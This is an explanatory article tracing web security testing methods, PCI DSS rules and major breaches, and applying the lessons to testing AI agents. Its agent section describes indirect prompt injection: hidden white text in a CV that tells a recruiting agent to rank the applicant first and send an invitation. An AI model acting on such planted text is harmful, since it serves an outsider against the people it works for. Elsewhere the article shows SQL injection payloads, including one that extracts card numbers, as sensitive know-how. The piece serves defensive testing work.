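# How security testing matured for web, mobile and cloud, and what that predicts for AI agents

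## What does a security test show, and when is a testing method mature?

Security testing means probing a computer system for weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Testers work with the owner's permission, try some of what an intruder would try, and report how far they got. In *CHECK penetration testing*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares it to a visit to the doctor, who looks for high blood pressure and treats it before it does damage.

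Security testing became well established first for web applications, then for mobile apps and cloud systems. In each field, practitioners listed common flaws, wrote procedures for finding them, built tools and set exams for testers, while regulators and industry bodies made some tests compulsory. Testers of AI agents, systems in which a language model acts through tools such as a browser or a mailbox, are now developing much the same framework. Whether it will work for agents depends on what tests could prove in the older fields and which properties of those systems made that proof possible.

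### Scan, penetration test and red team exercise

A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known weaknesses. The scanner identifies the software and versions a machine is running and compares them with a database of published flaws. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends scans as a quick way to find missing patches, outdated versions and bad settings. It also lists their drawbacks. Scanners raise many false alarms, miss whatever their databases lack, and rate each weakness by itself, although several minor weaknesses can add up to a serious one. A scan therefore shows that a weakness may be present, and a person still has to check whether it is.

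A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system, within an agreed scope and time, to show which weaknesses an attacker could use and to what effect. If the tester manages to exploit a suspected flaw, that confirms the flaw exists and shows what an intruder could gain from it, such as one customer's record or the whole database. The Center for Internet Security complains in its guidance on penetration testing that people often use "penetration test" and "vulnerability scan" interchangeably. The difference in effort alone is reason enough to distinguish them. A scan takes seconds or minutes per machine, while a penetration test takes days or weeks, according to *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) from the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the security rules for payment cards.

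A red team exercise is a longer attack that imitates a particular adversary. According to the *red team* entry in NIST's glossary, the team demonstrates the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders. The exercise tests the organisation as much as its software, so the team often works without the IT staff's knowledge to see whether anyone notices. It is a poor way to compile a list of flaws because, as Scarfone and colleagues point out, covert testers normally get in through the most rudimentary weakness they can find and leave many others undiscovered. In AI, "red teaming" is used much more loosely for any adversarial probing of a model or system, including one person typing hostile prompts for an afternoon.

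These tests are harder to tell apart in the market than their definitions suggest. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016), which draws on interviews with 54 people from test providers, their clients and coordinating bodies, reports that the security community had not agreed on how much manual checking turns a scan into a penetration test, or whether a penetration test must include actual exploitation. It also found that clients were receiving ambiguous and inconsistent services. Asking what the testers did is therefore more useful to a buyer than relying on the name of the test.

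### From agreed scope to retest

Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard has seven phases, but the sequence of work is much the same. That standard is summarised in *Penetration Testing Methodologies*, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a largely volunteer organisation.

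Planning a security test begins with deciding its scope. The UK government runs a scheme called CHECK for firms that test public bodies and critical infrastructure. Under NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), the scoping meeting must include the people who own the risk, technical staff who know the system, and a qualified team leader from the testing firm. They decide which system to attack, which threats to imitate and how much time a thorough test needs. If the customer insists on a test that the firm considers useless, the firm must record its advice and the customer's decision in the final report.

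The parties then write rules of engagement. These authorise the testers to do things that the organisation's policies forbid, and set practical details such as the permitted hours and what happens if the testers find a real intruder. They can also set when the test ends. In a case study by the PCI Security Standards Council, a clothing retailer and its testers agreed to stop once the testers had extracted data from either of two databases or gained command access to any web server.

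In the discovery phase, the testers list the target's machines and services and look up known flaws in each. In the attack phase, they try to exploit what they have found. A successful exploit often yields only partial access or new information about the network, so the testers return to discovery. They log each command with the time and the tool, partly so that the organisation can tell their actions from those of a real attacker. Afterwards, they remove the accounts and tools they added and write the report.

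A report with no serious findings means that these testers, with the permissions they had, did not get in during the time they had. Testing can prove that a flaw exists, but no number of failed attacks can prove that a system has none. NIST's control on the subject, reproduced on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* page, describes measuring resistance to adversaries within constraints of time, resources and skills. Attackers don't share the testers' constraints and can take as long as they like. Administrators also sometimes tighten their settings for the test and loosen them again afterwards, which Scarfone and colleagues list under "lack of realism".

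### What a finding consists of

Take an invented case. A customer of an online shop opens an invoice and notices that the page's address ends in 1001. The customer changes the number to 1002, and a stranger's invoice appears. A tester would write this up in four parts:

- **Condition:** the shop checks that a visitor has logged in, but does not check that the invoice belongs to that visitor.
- **Steps:** log in as customer A, then request invoice 1002, which belongs to customer B.
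- **Resulting state:** B's name, address and purchases are on A's screen.
- **Repair:** the server compares the invoice's owner with the logged-in customer and refuses the request if they differ.

Anyone with a test account can check this by repeating the steps and seeing B's invoice, so nobody has to trust the tester's skill or honesty. The *Reporting* chapter of OWASP's web testing guide therefore calls for each finding to include whatever the technical team needs to understand, replicate and fix the flaw. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) adds the capabilities the attacker must have and the conditions under which the attack succeeds. NCSC requires CHECK firms to confirm that a flaw is present wherever possible and to supply a solution for every flaw they report, with an alternative in case the customer cannot complete the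 full repair in reasonable time.

After the owner repairs a flaw, the tester runs a retest, repeating the same steps to see whether they now fail. According to Scarfone and colleagues, a retest can verify the repair only if it is a "mirror copy" of the original test. A retest covers only the flaws already found, and the PCI Security Standards Council cautions that similar ones may exist elsewhere in the application. The Council also cautions that a long delay before the retest may call for a new engagement, because the system will have changed.

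All of this assumes that the same steps on an unchanged system lead to the same result, and that a repair exists. The first assumption does not always hold for conventional software, since some flaws appear only when two requests arrive within milliseconds of each other, and a tester may need many tries to trigger them. But such flaws are a minority, and reports, repairs and retests all depend on repeatability.

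### When the target is an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a code shell. For example, a recruiting agent might read the CVs that arrive by email, rank the applicants and send interview invitations. An applicant could add a line of white text on a white background to a CV, telling the agent to rank them first and invite them at once. A human reader wouldn't see the line, but the model would receive it with the rest of the CV and may act on it.

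This is prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. It is indirect because the text arrives in material the model reads; in the direct form, the attacker types it into the chat. Allahbakhsh and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that the developer's instructions, the user's messages and any retrieved documents all reach the model in one shared natural-language context. The assistant already had the power to send invitations, and the applicant got it to use that power for an outsider's benefit without stealing a password or breaking into a server. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Whether such an attack counts as "penetration" is disputed, and some writers want to redefine the word.

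Now suppose the tester submits the same CV five times and the assistant sends the invitation in two of the runs. The same input to the same system can produce different behaviour on different runs, a property called nondeterminism. In language models, this commonly happens because the software picks each next word partly at random from several likely ones. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say a model's output also varies because of retrieved material and conversation history, but a changed web page or a longer conversation is a different input, even if the two runs look alike to the tester. Here, nondeterminism means only the variation that remains when everything the model receives is the same.

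The steps in the finding are correct and the flaw is real, but a developer who tries them once may see nothing happen. A retest that ends in a refusal may mean that the repair worked, or it may be a run that would have failed without the repair. Statistics is needed to work out how many repetitions it takes to tell which.

Prompt injection does not depend on randomness. An assistant that behaved identically on every run might still act on the white text every time, and a tester could then write up the attack as easily as the invoice flaw. The difficulty would be the last part of the finding, the repair. Randomness and prompt injection are therefore separate problems, and solving one would not solve the other.

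Agents also work as testers. Someone can give a language model a code shell and have it look for flaws in the online shop. The shop is then the target and the agent is a tool, so the agent's skill at finding flaws is no evidence that anyone knows how to test agents. An agent can be both tool and target in the same engagement, though, because a page of the shop could contain hidden text aimed at the agent examining it.

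### Five things called a standard

A good tester can use judgement to deal with an awkward target, but a whole field needs something written down to do the same. People tend to call the result a "standard", a term that covers at least five different things. The invoice flaw has a place in each.

An awareness list names common flaws so that developers and managers will look out for them. The best known is the OWASP Top 10, where the invoice flaw falls under "broken access control". A testing methodology is a written procedure that sets out what to test, how to test it and how to report the result. One example is OWASP's *Web Security Testing Guide*, where each test scenario has an identifier made up of a category and a number, so that testers can cite in their reports exactly which tests they ran. A verification standard lists requirements, each worded so that a tester can determine whether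 a system meets it, such as "a user can open only that user's own invoices". OWASP publishes one for web applications, the Application Security Verification Standard.

The remaining two are qualification or accreditation of testers, and rules that require tests. A qualification is a body's formal judgement that a person is competent to test, and accreditation is the same judgement about a firm. The leader of a CHECK team, for instance, must hold a title at "Principal" level or above from the UK Cyber Security Council. The PCI Security Standards Council lists several certificates that testers may hold but warns buyers to look at experience as well. Rules that require tests include the payment card standard, which, as the PCI Council described it in 2015, required a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change to the system.

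Real documents mix these together. NCSC's CHECK standard has separate parts on the requirements for firms and testers, how they must test and how they must write reports. It also makes the OWASP Top 10, a list meant to raise awareness, a compulsory minimum for web tests. The distinctions still matter when somebody claims compliance. A vendor who says its product "complies with the Top 10" has claimed very little, because the Top 10 is a list of common flaws and contains no requirements.

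### Six markers of maturity

When, then, is a testing method mature? The yardstick for the comparisons that follow is home-made, and no standards body stands behind it. It has six markers:

1. a shared list of flaws, so that two testers give the same weakness the same name;
2. written test procedures, so that they look for it in the same way;
3. common tools, which take over the repetitive part of the work;
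4. qualified testers, whom a buyer can recognise before paying them;
5. a rule requiring tests, which brings in organisations that would never have volunteered;
6. evidence that testing reduces harm.

Each marker is a matter of degree. A tool may be widely used and still need an expert to use it well. For example, NCSC will not accept a CHECK test that relies on automated scanners without interpreting their output. The sixth marker differs in kind from the first five, which describe what a field has built. A field could build all five and sell many tests without making its customers any safer.

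The markers are also biased towards fields that develop as web, mobile and cloud testing did, because they are drawn from the history of those fields. If the makers of AI agents found a way to limit the damage by design, so that hidden text in a CV could never trigger an invitation, they might need fewer tests and would score poorly on several markers, even though their users were better off.

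## How did web application testing become a written method?

Penetration testing is older than the web. According to *A Brief History of Penetration Testing*, the US Air Force began evaluating the security of its time-shared computers, machines that many people used at once, in 1971. A year later James P. Anderson published a report on how to evaluate a system's security step by step, including by trying to exploit its weaknesses. In the same period the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense formed small "tiger teams" of specialists who tried to break into the military's own systems. The practice spread to private companies in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1995 the release of SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, let a much wider public scan networks.

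Such scanners look for published flaws, so they suit a mail server that thousands of organisations run in the same version. They are of little use on an online shop's ordering page, which the shop has usually written itself. Web application testers needed a description of the mistakes programmers tend to make and a way to look for each one in code they had never seen.

### The first two classes of web flaw

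In *The origins of Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)*, Grossman (2006) recalls that practitioners in the 1990s called web application security "CGI security", after the common gateway interface, an early way for web servers to run programs.

On 25 December 1998 the hacker magazine *Phrack* published *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), which contained the first public description of what later became known as SQL injection. SQL is the language most applications use to query a database. The article reported that Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 accepted several commands in one line. If a web page pasted a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor could add a second command and the database would run both. A colleague of rain.forest.puppy told Microsoft, which replied, according to the article, that this was not a problem. Having tried only one database product, rain.forest.puppy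 asked readers whether Oracle and others had the same weakness.

In February 2000, *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, 2000) described how the technique had worked against a real site's forum software. Litchfield's *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages* then showed how an attacker could work out a database's structure from the error messages a web server displayed to visitors.

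By then there was a second class of flaw, cross-site scripting. A site copies a visitor's text into a page without checking it, and a script hidden in the text runs in somebody's browser as if the site had written it. Microsoft engineers chose the name in January 2000, according to Microsoft's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009). On 2 February, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which collects and publishes reports of security flaws, issued an advisory jointly with four US government bodies. CERT had received no reports of attacks. Shockro (2000), who forwarded the advisory to the Bugtraq mailing list as *Fwd: CERT Advisory CA-2000-02*, wondered whether the flaw was more than an annoyance.

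Microsoft's *Information on Cross-Site Scripting Security Vulnerability* (2000), posted the same day, explained that the flaw was equally possible on every vendor's products and came from common coding practices. A vendor could patch its own server software, but no patch would correct the pages that a site's developers had written, so somebody had to examine each site. Howard's *When Output Turns Bad* (2002) estimated that the flaw, which nobody had heard of three years earlier, was now turning up once or twice a day.

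### An open manual for a secretive trade

Companies could hire security testers but had little means of judging their work. The programme of a hacker conference, 2600's *Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual* (2002), describes testing firms that advertised their own confidential methods. Often the method did not exist, and the firm ran a commercial scanner over a list of machines.

In response, Pete Herzog wrote the *Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual* (OSSTMM), whose original version Herzog (2002) dates to 18 December 2000. Herzog told Jankowski and Wreski (2001) that he got off a train with the outline of a method and, as his wife remembered it, immediately announced that he would give it away online. He called the first draft "very pathetic", but the people who downloaded it were enthusiastic, and version 1.0 appeared in 2001. Herzog's Institute for Security and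 Open Methodologies released version 2.1 in August 2003. In the release notice, Help Net Security's *The Institute for Security and Open Methodologies Announces 2.1 Release* (2003), the institute contrasted the manual with vaguer "best practices" and stressed that it specified exactly which items to test.

According to OWASP's summary, the manual covers buildings, people, wireless links, telecommunications and data networks, along with security metrics and a standard report format. This breadth let a buyer ask two firms for the same kind of examination. The manual was less helpful to someone testing a web application, and OWASP describes it as a supporting reference rather than a hands-on guide to application testing.

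### OWASP's list, checklist and guide

The hands-on guide came from OWASP, which started in 2001 as the Open Web Application Security Project. Its early publications were for developers. OWASP released the first version of its Developer Guide in 2002 and the first Top 10 in 2003, and it has revised the Top 10 every three to four years since, according to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026).

Testers got their first document on 13 April 2004, when *New PenTest Checklist from OWASP* (Williams, 2004) announced a list of issues that any penetration test of a web application should cover. Williams wrote that many of OWASP's followers, especially financial firms, had asked for it so that their own testers and outside suppliers would work consistently. A company could attach the list to an invitation to tender, measure a supplier's work against it, or tick off the items during a test. Testers chose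 their own techniques. When OWASP issued version 1.1 in July, *OWASP Penetration Test Checklist v1.1* (Daniel, 2004) reported that volunteers had already translated the checklist into Korean and Spanish, and that a guide to testing for specific flaws such as SQL injection was well under way.

Daniel Cuthbert led the Testing Guide project from 2003 and Eoin Keary from 2005, according to OWASP's *Testing Guide Frontispiece* (2014). Version 1.0 appeared in December 2004. Keary's main change was to move the text to a wiki, where outsiders could contribute more easily. Matteo Meucci then organised a complete rewrite. Meucci (2007), in *New release*, describes recruiting 39 authors and 20 reviewers in the autumn of 2006 and publishing version 2 on 10 February 2007, a little over eight years after the *Phrack* article. Version 2 had 272 pages and 46 tests, then called "controls", in eight categories.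 One of its authors was David Litchfield, who had shown how much error messages gave away.

OWASP finished version 3 of its testing guide in December 2008 and version 4 in September 2014. The number of test cases grew from 64 to 87, with new chapters on identity management, error handling, cryptography and code that runs in the visitor's browser. Version 4 warned testers against simply accepting the list, and encouraged them to devise cases for the application they were testing and share any that might be useful elsewhere. Much of the guide's growth depended on testers sharing what they found so that others could check for it routinely.

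### Three documents for other needs

The Testing Guide covers web flaws in detail, while NIST Special Publication 800-115 (Scarfone and colleagues, 2008) covers security assessments in general. The NIST guide groups techniques by whether they review what an organisation already has, identify and analyse targets, or validate suspected weaknesses. Penetration testing belongs to the last group. For US agencies, the guide placed penetration testing within a larger programme and provided a government document to cite.

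The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) covers a single engagement from beginning to end in seven phases: pre-engagement interactions, intelligence gathering, threat modelling, vulnerability analysis, exploitation, post-exploitation and reporting. Threat modelling means working out who might attack and what they would want, and post-exploitation covers what the tester does after getting in. Technical guidelines accompany the phases. OWASP, in an older comparison of methodologies, credits these guidelines with explaining the reasons for tests and recommending tools as well as giving instructions.

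OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) starts instead with what a sound application must do. According to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, version 1.0 dates from 2008, and general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 cover how an organisation manages security but don't specify what an application must do. A development team can use the ASVS requirements while writing code, and a customer can put them in a contract. Version 5.0.0, released in May 2025, has about 350 requirements in 17 categories, according to Intertek's *OWASP Release Version 5.0 of the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*. Cuthbert, the Testing Guide's first lead, is now one of the standard's three leads.

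### One test, from apostrophe to retest

The test for SQL injection, WSTG-INPV-05 in the current Testing Guide, is an example of a written test. Y-Security's *Testing for SQL Injection* (2026) reproduces the procedure. The tester first lists every input that might end up in a database query, including hidden form fields and cookies, and then tries each one separately.

Suppose the online shop has a search box, and a customer types "lamp". The shop's program pastes the word into a query:

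```sql
SELECT title, price FROM products WHERE title = 'lamp'
```

The two apostrophes tell the database where the search text begins and ends. The tester now types `lamp'`, with an apostrophe of their own:

```sql
SELECT title, price FROM products WHERE title = 'lamp''
```

The apostrophes no longer pair up, so the database cannot parse the command and returns an error. On a Microsoft database, the error message might contain the words "Unclosed quotation mark". A customer searching for a "children's lamp" could cause the same error by accident.

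The error is only a hint. To confirm the flaw, the tester submits two searches that differ in a single character, `lamp' AND '1'='1` and `lamp' AND '1'='2`. If the program pastes them in as before, the queries end like this:

```sql
... WHERE title = 'lamp' AND '1'='1'
... WHERE title = 'lamp' AND '1'='2'
```

The first search returns the lamp because one equals one, while the second returns nothing because one does not equal two. A shop without this flaw would treat both entries as product names and find no match for either. The different results show that the visitor's text is changing the logic of the command. This check works even when a site hides its error messages. If the pages look the same whatever the tester sends, the tester can add a command that makes the database pause and then time the reply.

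It remains to show what an attacker could gain. SQL's `UNION` operator joins the results of two queries, so the tester might search for this:

```sql
nothing' UNION SELECT card_number, 1 FROM cards --
```

The two dashes make the database ignore whatever follows, including the leftover apostrophe. The number 1 is there because both queries must return the same number of columns. If the shop has a table of that name and its database account is allowed to read it, the page shows card numbers instead of lamps. Y-Security warns against a popular variant that uses the always-true condition `OR 1=1`. An application may reuse the same input in several queries, and if one of them deletes records, the tester could delete every record in a table.

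For the repair, OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends a parameterised query. The developer writes the whole command in advance and leaves a placeholder for the visitor's text:

```sql
SELECT title, price FROM products WHERE title = ?
```

The program passes the text to the database separately, as a value for the placeholder. By then the command is fixed, so nothing in the value can alter it, and the database treats an apostrophe in a title like any other character.

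In the retest, the tester repeats the earlier steps. `lamp'` now produces an ordinary "no products found" page, the true and false conditions give identical results, and the `UNION` search returns no card numbers. The tester also searches for "lamp" to make sure the search box still works, since a broken search would pass all the other checks.

Parameters do not work for table names, column names or sort direction, so there the developer has to accept only values from a fixed list. OWASP strongly discourages the older remedy of doubling every apostrophe a visitor types, because it cannot guarantee that this stops every attack. When rain.forest.puppy publicly described the flaw in 1998, he suggested doubling apostrophes but added that it was best to pass the visitor's input as parameters to procedures stored on the database server.

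### Why this flaw suited a checklist

A SQL injection test written for one online shop works on another because both send commands to their databases in much the same language. Dougherty (2012) notes in *Practical Identification of SQL Injection Vulnerabilities* that the causes of these vulnerabilities can occur in almost any web application, whatever its programming language or framework. Databases differ in their error messages and comment syntax, but a guide can list the variants.

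The tester also needs to know very little about the business, because an apostrophe should not cause a database error in any application. By contrast, to recognise a flaw that lets one customer open another's invoice, the tester must know which customer is entitled to see which invoice. In a hospital or a bank, such rules may be complicated. A checklist can include this kind of flaw too, but the tester has to work out the right answer for each application.

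Y-Security tells testers to change one input at a time and hold the others constant, so they can tell which one is vulnerable. If the application always responds the same way to the same input, a difference between two pages is evidence of a flaw.

Finally, developers can repair the flaw in the same way across languages and products, because a database can keep commands separate from data, which a language model cannot do. A report can therefore name the faulty input and the fix in a few lines.

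The flaw still persisted, because developers had to use the fix in every query and an attacker needed only one query that somebody had missed. Thirteen years after the *Phrack* article, SQL injection ranked first in a 2011 list of the most dangerous software errors that Dougherty cites. The Pwnie Awards, annual security-community prizes, credited rain.forest.puppy with the discovery in a year when automated attacks had reportedly compromised more than half a million websites.

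### Tools that made the procedure routine

The test is tedious to do by hand because a large site may have hundreds of inputs. Many of them, such as cookies, have no box on the screen to type in. Testers can change these inputs with an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the website and lets them read and alter each request before it goes out. A scanner reduces the tedium by sending the apostrophes, the true and false conditions and the timed pauses automatically. Beginners can learn on practice applications, which are deliberately built with many known flaws and are legal to attack.

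Dougherty's guide, written for the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, shows how well these tools worked together by 2012. All of them were free. The proxy was OWASP's Zed Attack Proxy (ZAP), the scanner was sqlmap, and the targets came from an OWASP collection of vulnerable applications. Dougherty wrote for administrators who ran web applications that other people had written, so a technique that had once been new to *Phrack*'s readers was now a task for ordinary IT staff.

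In one demonstration, Dougherty browsed a site through ZAP, had it follow links to find pages that were easy to miss, and chose an address that ended in a number. The page belonged to a real WordPress add-on with a flaw published in 2008. Dougherty gave the address to sqlmap, which confirmed in 30 requests that the number was open to injection by three techniques. The timestamps in its log span 17 seconds. A login form in a practice application took 39 requests, and another practice page took 106.

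In that last case, sqlmap first checked whether the page was "stable", meaning that it came back the same when nothing had changed. The tool infers a flaw from differences between pages, so if the page varied by itself, the variation could look like an effect of the attack.

The results of the demonstrations also depended heavily on the tester. ZAP had tried a simple injection while following links on the WordPress site and reported no success, although the flaw was there. The page that took 106 requests was behind a login, and sqlmap would have missed the page's flaw if Dougherty had not copied the login cookie from the proxy. Attackers also used sqlmap, and Dougherty insisted on explicit permission and a separate test environment because the tools could destroy data.

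### The current editions

Routine scanning has also changed how OWASP compiles the Top 10. The eighth edition, OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), draws on test results from more than 2.8 million applications, supplied by security companies and other contributors. OWASP counted how many applications had each type of flaw, regardless of how often the flaw occurred in each one. Otherwise, findings from automated tools, which list every instance separately, would have far outnumbered those from human testers, who tend to report a repeated flaw once.

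Broken access control, the category of the invoice flaw, ranks first, followed by security misconfiguration, software supply chain failures and cryptographic failures. Injection, which covers both SQL injection and cross-site scripting, is fifth, down from third in 2021. The other five are insecure design, authentication failures, software or data integrity failures, logging and alerting failures, and mishandling of exceptional conditions. Because the list is a ranking, injection's fall may reflect the rise of other categories as much as any decline in injection itself.

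OWASP acknowledges that its data are mostly limited to flaws the industry can test for automatically. It can take years for researchers to find a new kind of flaw and work out a test, and for toolmakers to add that test to their tools. Some risks may never become reliably testable. OWASP therefore chooses eight of the ten categories from the data and the other two from a survey of practitioners. Supply chain failures, which arise in the outside components and build systems that an application relies on, were a top concern in the survey but scarcely appeared in the test results. OWASP suspects this is because they are hard to test for.

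The Testing Guide has moved more slowly. Its current release is still version 4.2, which victoria.dev's *OWASP Web Security Testing Guide v4.2 released* (2020) announced on 3 December 2020. The release before 4.2 took the guide off the wiki, which had once made contributing easier but which the maintainers had come to find cumbersome. Volunteers are drafting version 5.0 in public. Test numbers may change between versions, so OWASP asks testers to include the version when they cite a test in a report.

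## Who required security tests, and who was qualified to do them?

In the 2000s, Visa and MasterCard used their contracts to make security testing compulsory for online shops. They could do this because few shops can survive without taking cards. OWASP's volunteers could publish a test procedure, but they had no way to make shops follow it.

### Testing as a condition of taking cards

Visa introduced a security programme for card data in 2001, and the other card companies ran programmes of their own. In December 2004 they agreed on a single set of rules, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004) is the first version. Three of its clauses created work for testers or drew on their writings:

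- **Scans (11.2):** a business must scan its network from inside and outside at least every quarter and after any significant change. Only a vendor approved by the card industry may do the external scans.
- **Penetration tests (11.3):** a business must have its network and applications tested at least once a year and after any significant upgrade.
- **Web software (6.5):** developers must follow guidelines such as OWASP's and prevent ten kinds of flaw, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting and broken access control. The clause cites OWASP's Top Ten by name.

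OWASP's awareness list became part of a commercial obligation the year after it was first published. But the clause on penetration tests was a single sentence that named no method, so a business could satisfy it with a thorough examination or with something much closer to a scan.

Few countries made the standard law. The card companies enforced it through the banks and processors that connect shops to the card networks. Schneier (2005), in *CardSystems Exposes 40 Million Identities*, attributed the companies' interest to fear for their brands. Yvette Clarke, who chaired the subcommittee, described the arrangement at a congressional hearing in March 2009, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010). Small merchants certified themselves, while large ones needed approval from an outside auditor called a "qualified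 security assessor". The card companies could fine merchants that did not comply or bar them from taking their cards. Clarke put the cost of compliance for the largest merchants at up to $18 million a year.

### CardSystems: approved, then robbed

CardSystems Solutions processed card payments for more than 100,000 small and medium-sized American businesses. In *Statement of John M. Perry* (2005), the company's chief executive told Congress that the security firm Cable & Wireless had audited CardSystems in late 2003 and found it compliant with Visa's programme, the forerunner of PCI DSS. Visa approved the company in June 2004.

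That September, an intruder attacked the web application that merchants used to look up their transactions. The intruder used SQL injection, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of CardSystems Solutions, Inc* (2006), and installed programs that collected data from the cards' magnetic stripes and, from November, sent it out every four days. The theft was already under way when Visa issued the new standard in December.

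Estimates of the loss vary because exposure is easier to establish than theft. About 40 million accounts may have been exposed, but investigators could confirm the export of only 263,000 records. Perry said in July 2005 that nobody had notified the company of any fraud. A year later, the Federal Trade Commission put the fraudulent purchases at several million dollars.

*Statement of David B. Watson* (Watson, 2005) gives the account of Merrick Bank, which had refused to work with CardSystems until Visa certified it. CardSystems chose the auditor from Visa's list and paid for the audit itself. A later forensic investigation found that CardSystems had been storing card data against the rules since 1998. The auditor did not object to this in the audit report or mention the weaknesses in the servers. Investigators also found traces of unauthorised activity from April 2004, two months before Visa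 gave its approval.

The Commission faulted CardSystems for never adequately assessing its web application for SQL injection, a well-known attack with simple, inexpensive defences. *Phrack* had published the technique almost six years before the break-in. In July 2005 Visa and American Express announced they would stop using CardSystems. The company later settled with the Commission and accepted independent security audits every other year for 20 years, according to Pinsent Masons' *FTC settles with CardSystems over data breach*. Merrick Bank also sued Savvis, which had taken over the auditor's business, and claimed losses of $16 million, Digital Transactions News reported. Approving a company would become much riskier for auditors if they could be liable for a breach there.

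### TJX: known faults, suspended fines

TJX, an American discount clothing retailer, had never reached compliance. It believed that intruders first got in through the wireless networks of two Miami stores in July 2005. Those networks used WEP, an encryption method that was easy to defeat. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Report of an Investigation into the Security, Collection and Retention* (2007) notes that the engineering institute behind WEP had recommended a stronger method, WPA, in June 2003. The first PCI standard did not yet require WPA, as the report also says, but it did tell businesses never to rely on WEP alone to protect card data.

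TJX did not discover suspicious software until December 2006. It first estimated that the breach affected 45 million cards. Banks suing the company put the number at 94 million accounts. They also cited a Visa official's estimate of $68 million to $83 million in fraud on Visa accounts alone (Insurance Journal, 2007).

More testing may not have helped TJX. According to court filings summarised in eWeek's *TJX Intruder Moved 80GB of Data Without Detection*, a 2004 report had already listed serious deficiencies, many of which TJX left unrepaired. A consultant later found that the company failed nine of the standard's twelve requirements. These are allegations by the banks' lawyers, but a letter from Visa shows that it also knew of the problems. Schuman (2007), in *Visa Gave TJX Until 2009 to Get PCI Compliant*, reports that in December 2005 Visa suspended fines until the end of 2008, provided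 that TJX kept working on repairs. By then, the intruders had been inside TJX's systems for months. Visa still fined TJX's bank $880,000 in the summer of 2007.

TJX moved all its stores to WPA and set aside $256 million for the costs of the breach, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. Visa became less patient with other merchants and threatened heavy fines and higher transaction fees for those that did not comply by the end of September 2007, according to Computerworld's *One year later*.

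### Heartland: the wrong side of the boundary

Intruders breached Heartland Payment Systems, a larger processor than CardSystems, with the same kind of attack. Cheney (2010) describes it in *Heartland Payment Systems*, based on a workshop with the company's chief executive, Robert Carr. In late 2007 the intruders used SQL injection on a web form whose code was about six years old. This got them into the corporate network, which was separate from the payment network. They spent almost six months finding a way into the payment network, then installed software that copied card details in transit. The breach exposed perhaps 100 million cards (Brenner, 2009).

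Assessors certified Heartland several times while the flaw was present. Electronic Payments International (2009) reported that the last certificate before the discovery dated from April 2008. The intruders were already in the corporate network by then. Carr blamed the assessors, but also said that auditors need a wide scope. Even a highly skilled examiner would have missed a form on the corporate network if the examination covered only the payment network.

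Carr thought assessors should also tell one another which attacks they were seeing. About 100 firms were approved to assess compliance, and he suspected that competition and their clients' privacy kept them from sharing. Heartland helped set up a council where payment processors could exchange this information in confidence. Heartland also promoted end-to-end encryption, which keeps card data unreadable along its whole route, so intruders who reach the network can't use it.

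Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies and restored it after a new assessment in April 2009. In January 2010, Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to the banks that had issued the affected Visa cards, according to Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement* (2010).

Clarke told the 2009 hearing that the supermarket chain Hannaford received its certificate on 28 February 2008, one day after learning that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. Clarke also complained that the standard did not require penetration tests often enough. The full committee's chairman, Bennie Thompson, objected that companies could complete a checklist without becoming secure.

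A compliance assessment is separate from a penetration test, which partly explains these results. The assessor checks, among many other things, that somebody has carried out the required tests, and may do so by reading records and interviewing staff, so a poor test can pass a careful assessment. Famous breaches are also a biased sample because they leave out companies whose testers found the flaw in time.

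### A method becomes compulsory

For its first decade, PCI DSS required a penetration test without prescribing a method. Version 3.0, published in November 2013, called for an "industry-accepted" methodology and named the NIST guide, SP 800-115, as an example. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *PCI DSS 3.0* (2013), the requirement became binding on 1 July 2015, ten and a half years after the first version.

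According to E-Commerce Times, the test now also had to cover the entire environment in which a business keeps or handles card data, and the tester had to attack it from both inside and outside the network. If the business relied on barriers to separate that environment from its other systems, like the one the Heartland intruders had crossed, the tester had to check that they worked.

The new version, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard, v3.0* (2013), also changed OWASP's position by mentioning its guide alongside those of two other organisations, SANS and CERT. The standard still lists ten groups of flaws, but it tells businesses to follow best practice as it changes, so their contracts don't hold them to an outdated list.

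The same document gives businesses two options for websites open to the public. A business can have specialists review the application at least once a year and after any change, then correct every flaw they find and have the application reviewed again. Or it can install a firewall that inspects web traffic and blocks known attacks. This protects a badly written page but doesn't repair it. Either way, the business still needs a separate yearly penetration test.

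Testing was compulsory, but only 23.8% of companies met all the controls in the testing requirement between 2011 and 2013, the worst result for any requirement. These figures come from Verizon, whose staff investigated compliance, and are quoted in Computing Security (2014). Under version 4.0.1, according to SecurityMetrics' *PCI Requirement 11*, businesses still need external scans every quarter and a penetration test every year, as they did in 2004. Internal scanners must now also log in to the systems they examine, which lets them detect more.

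### How hackers became employable

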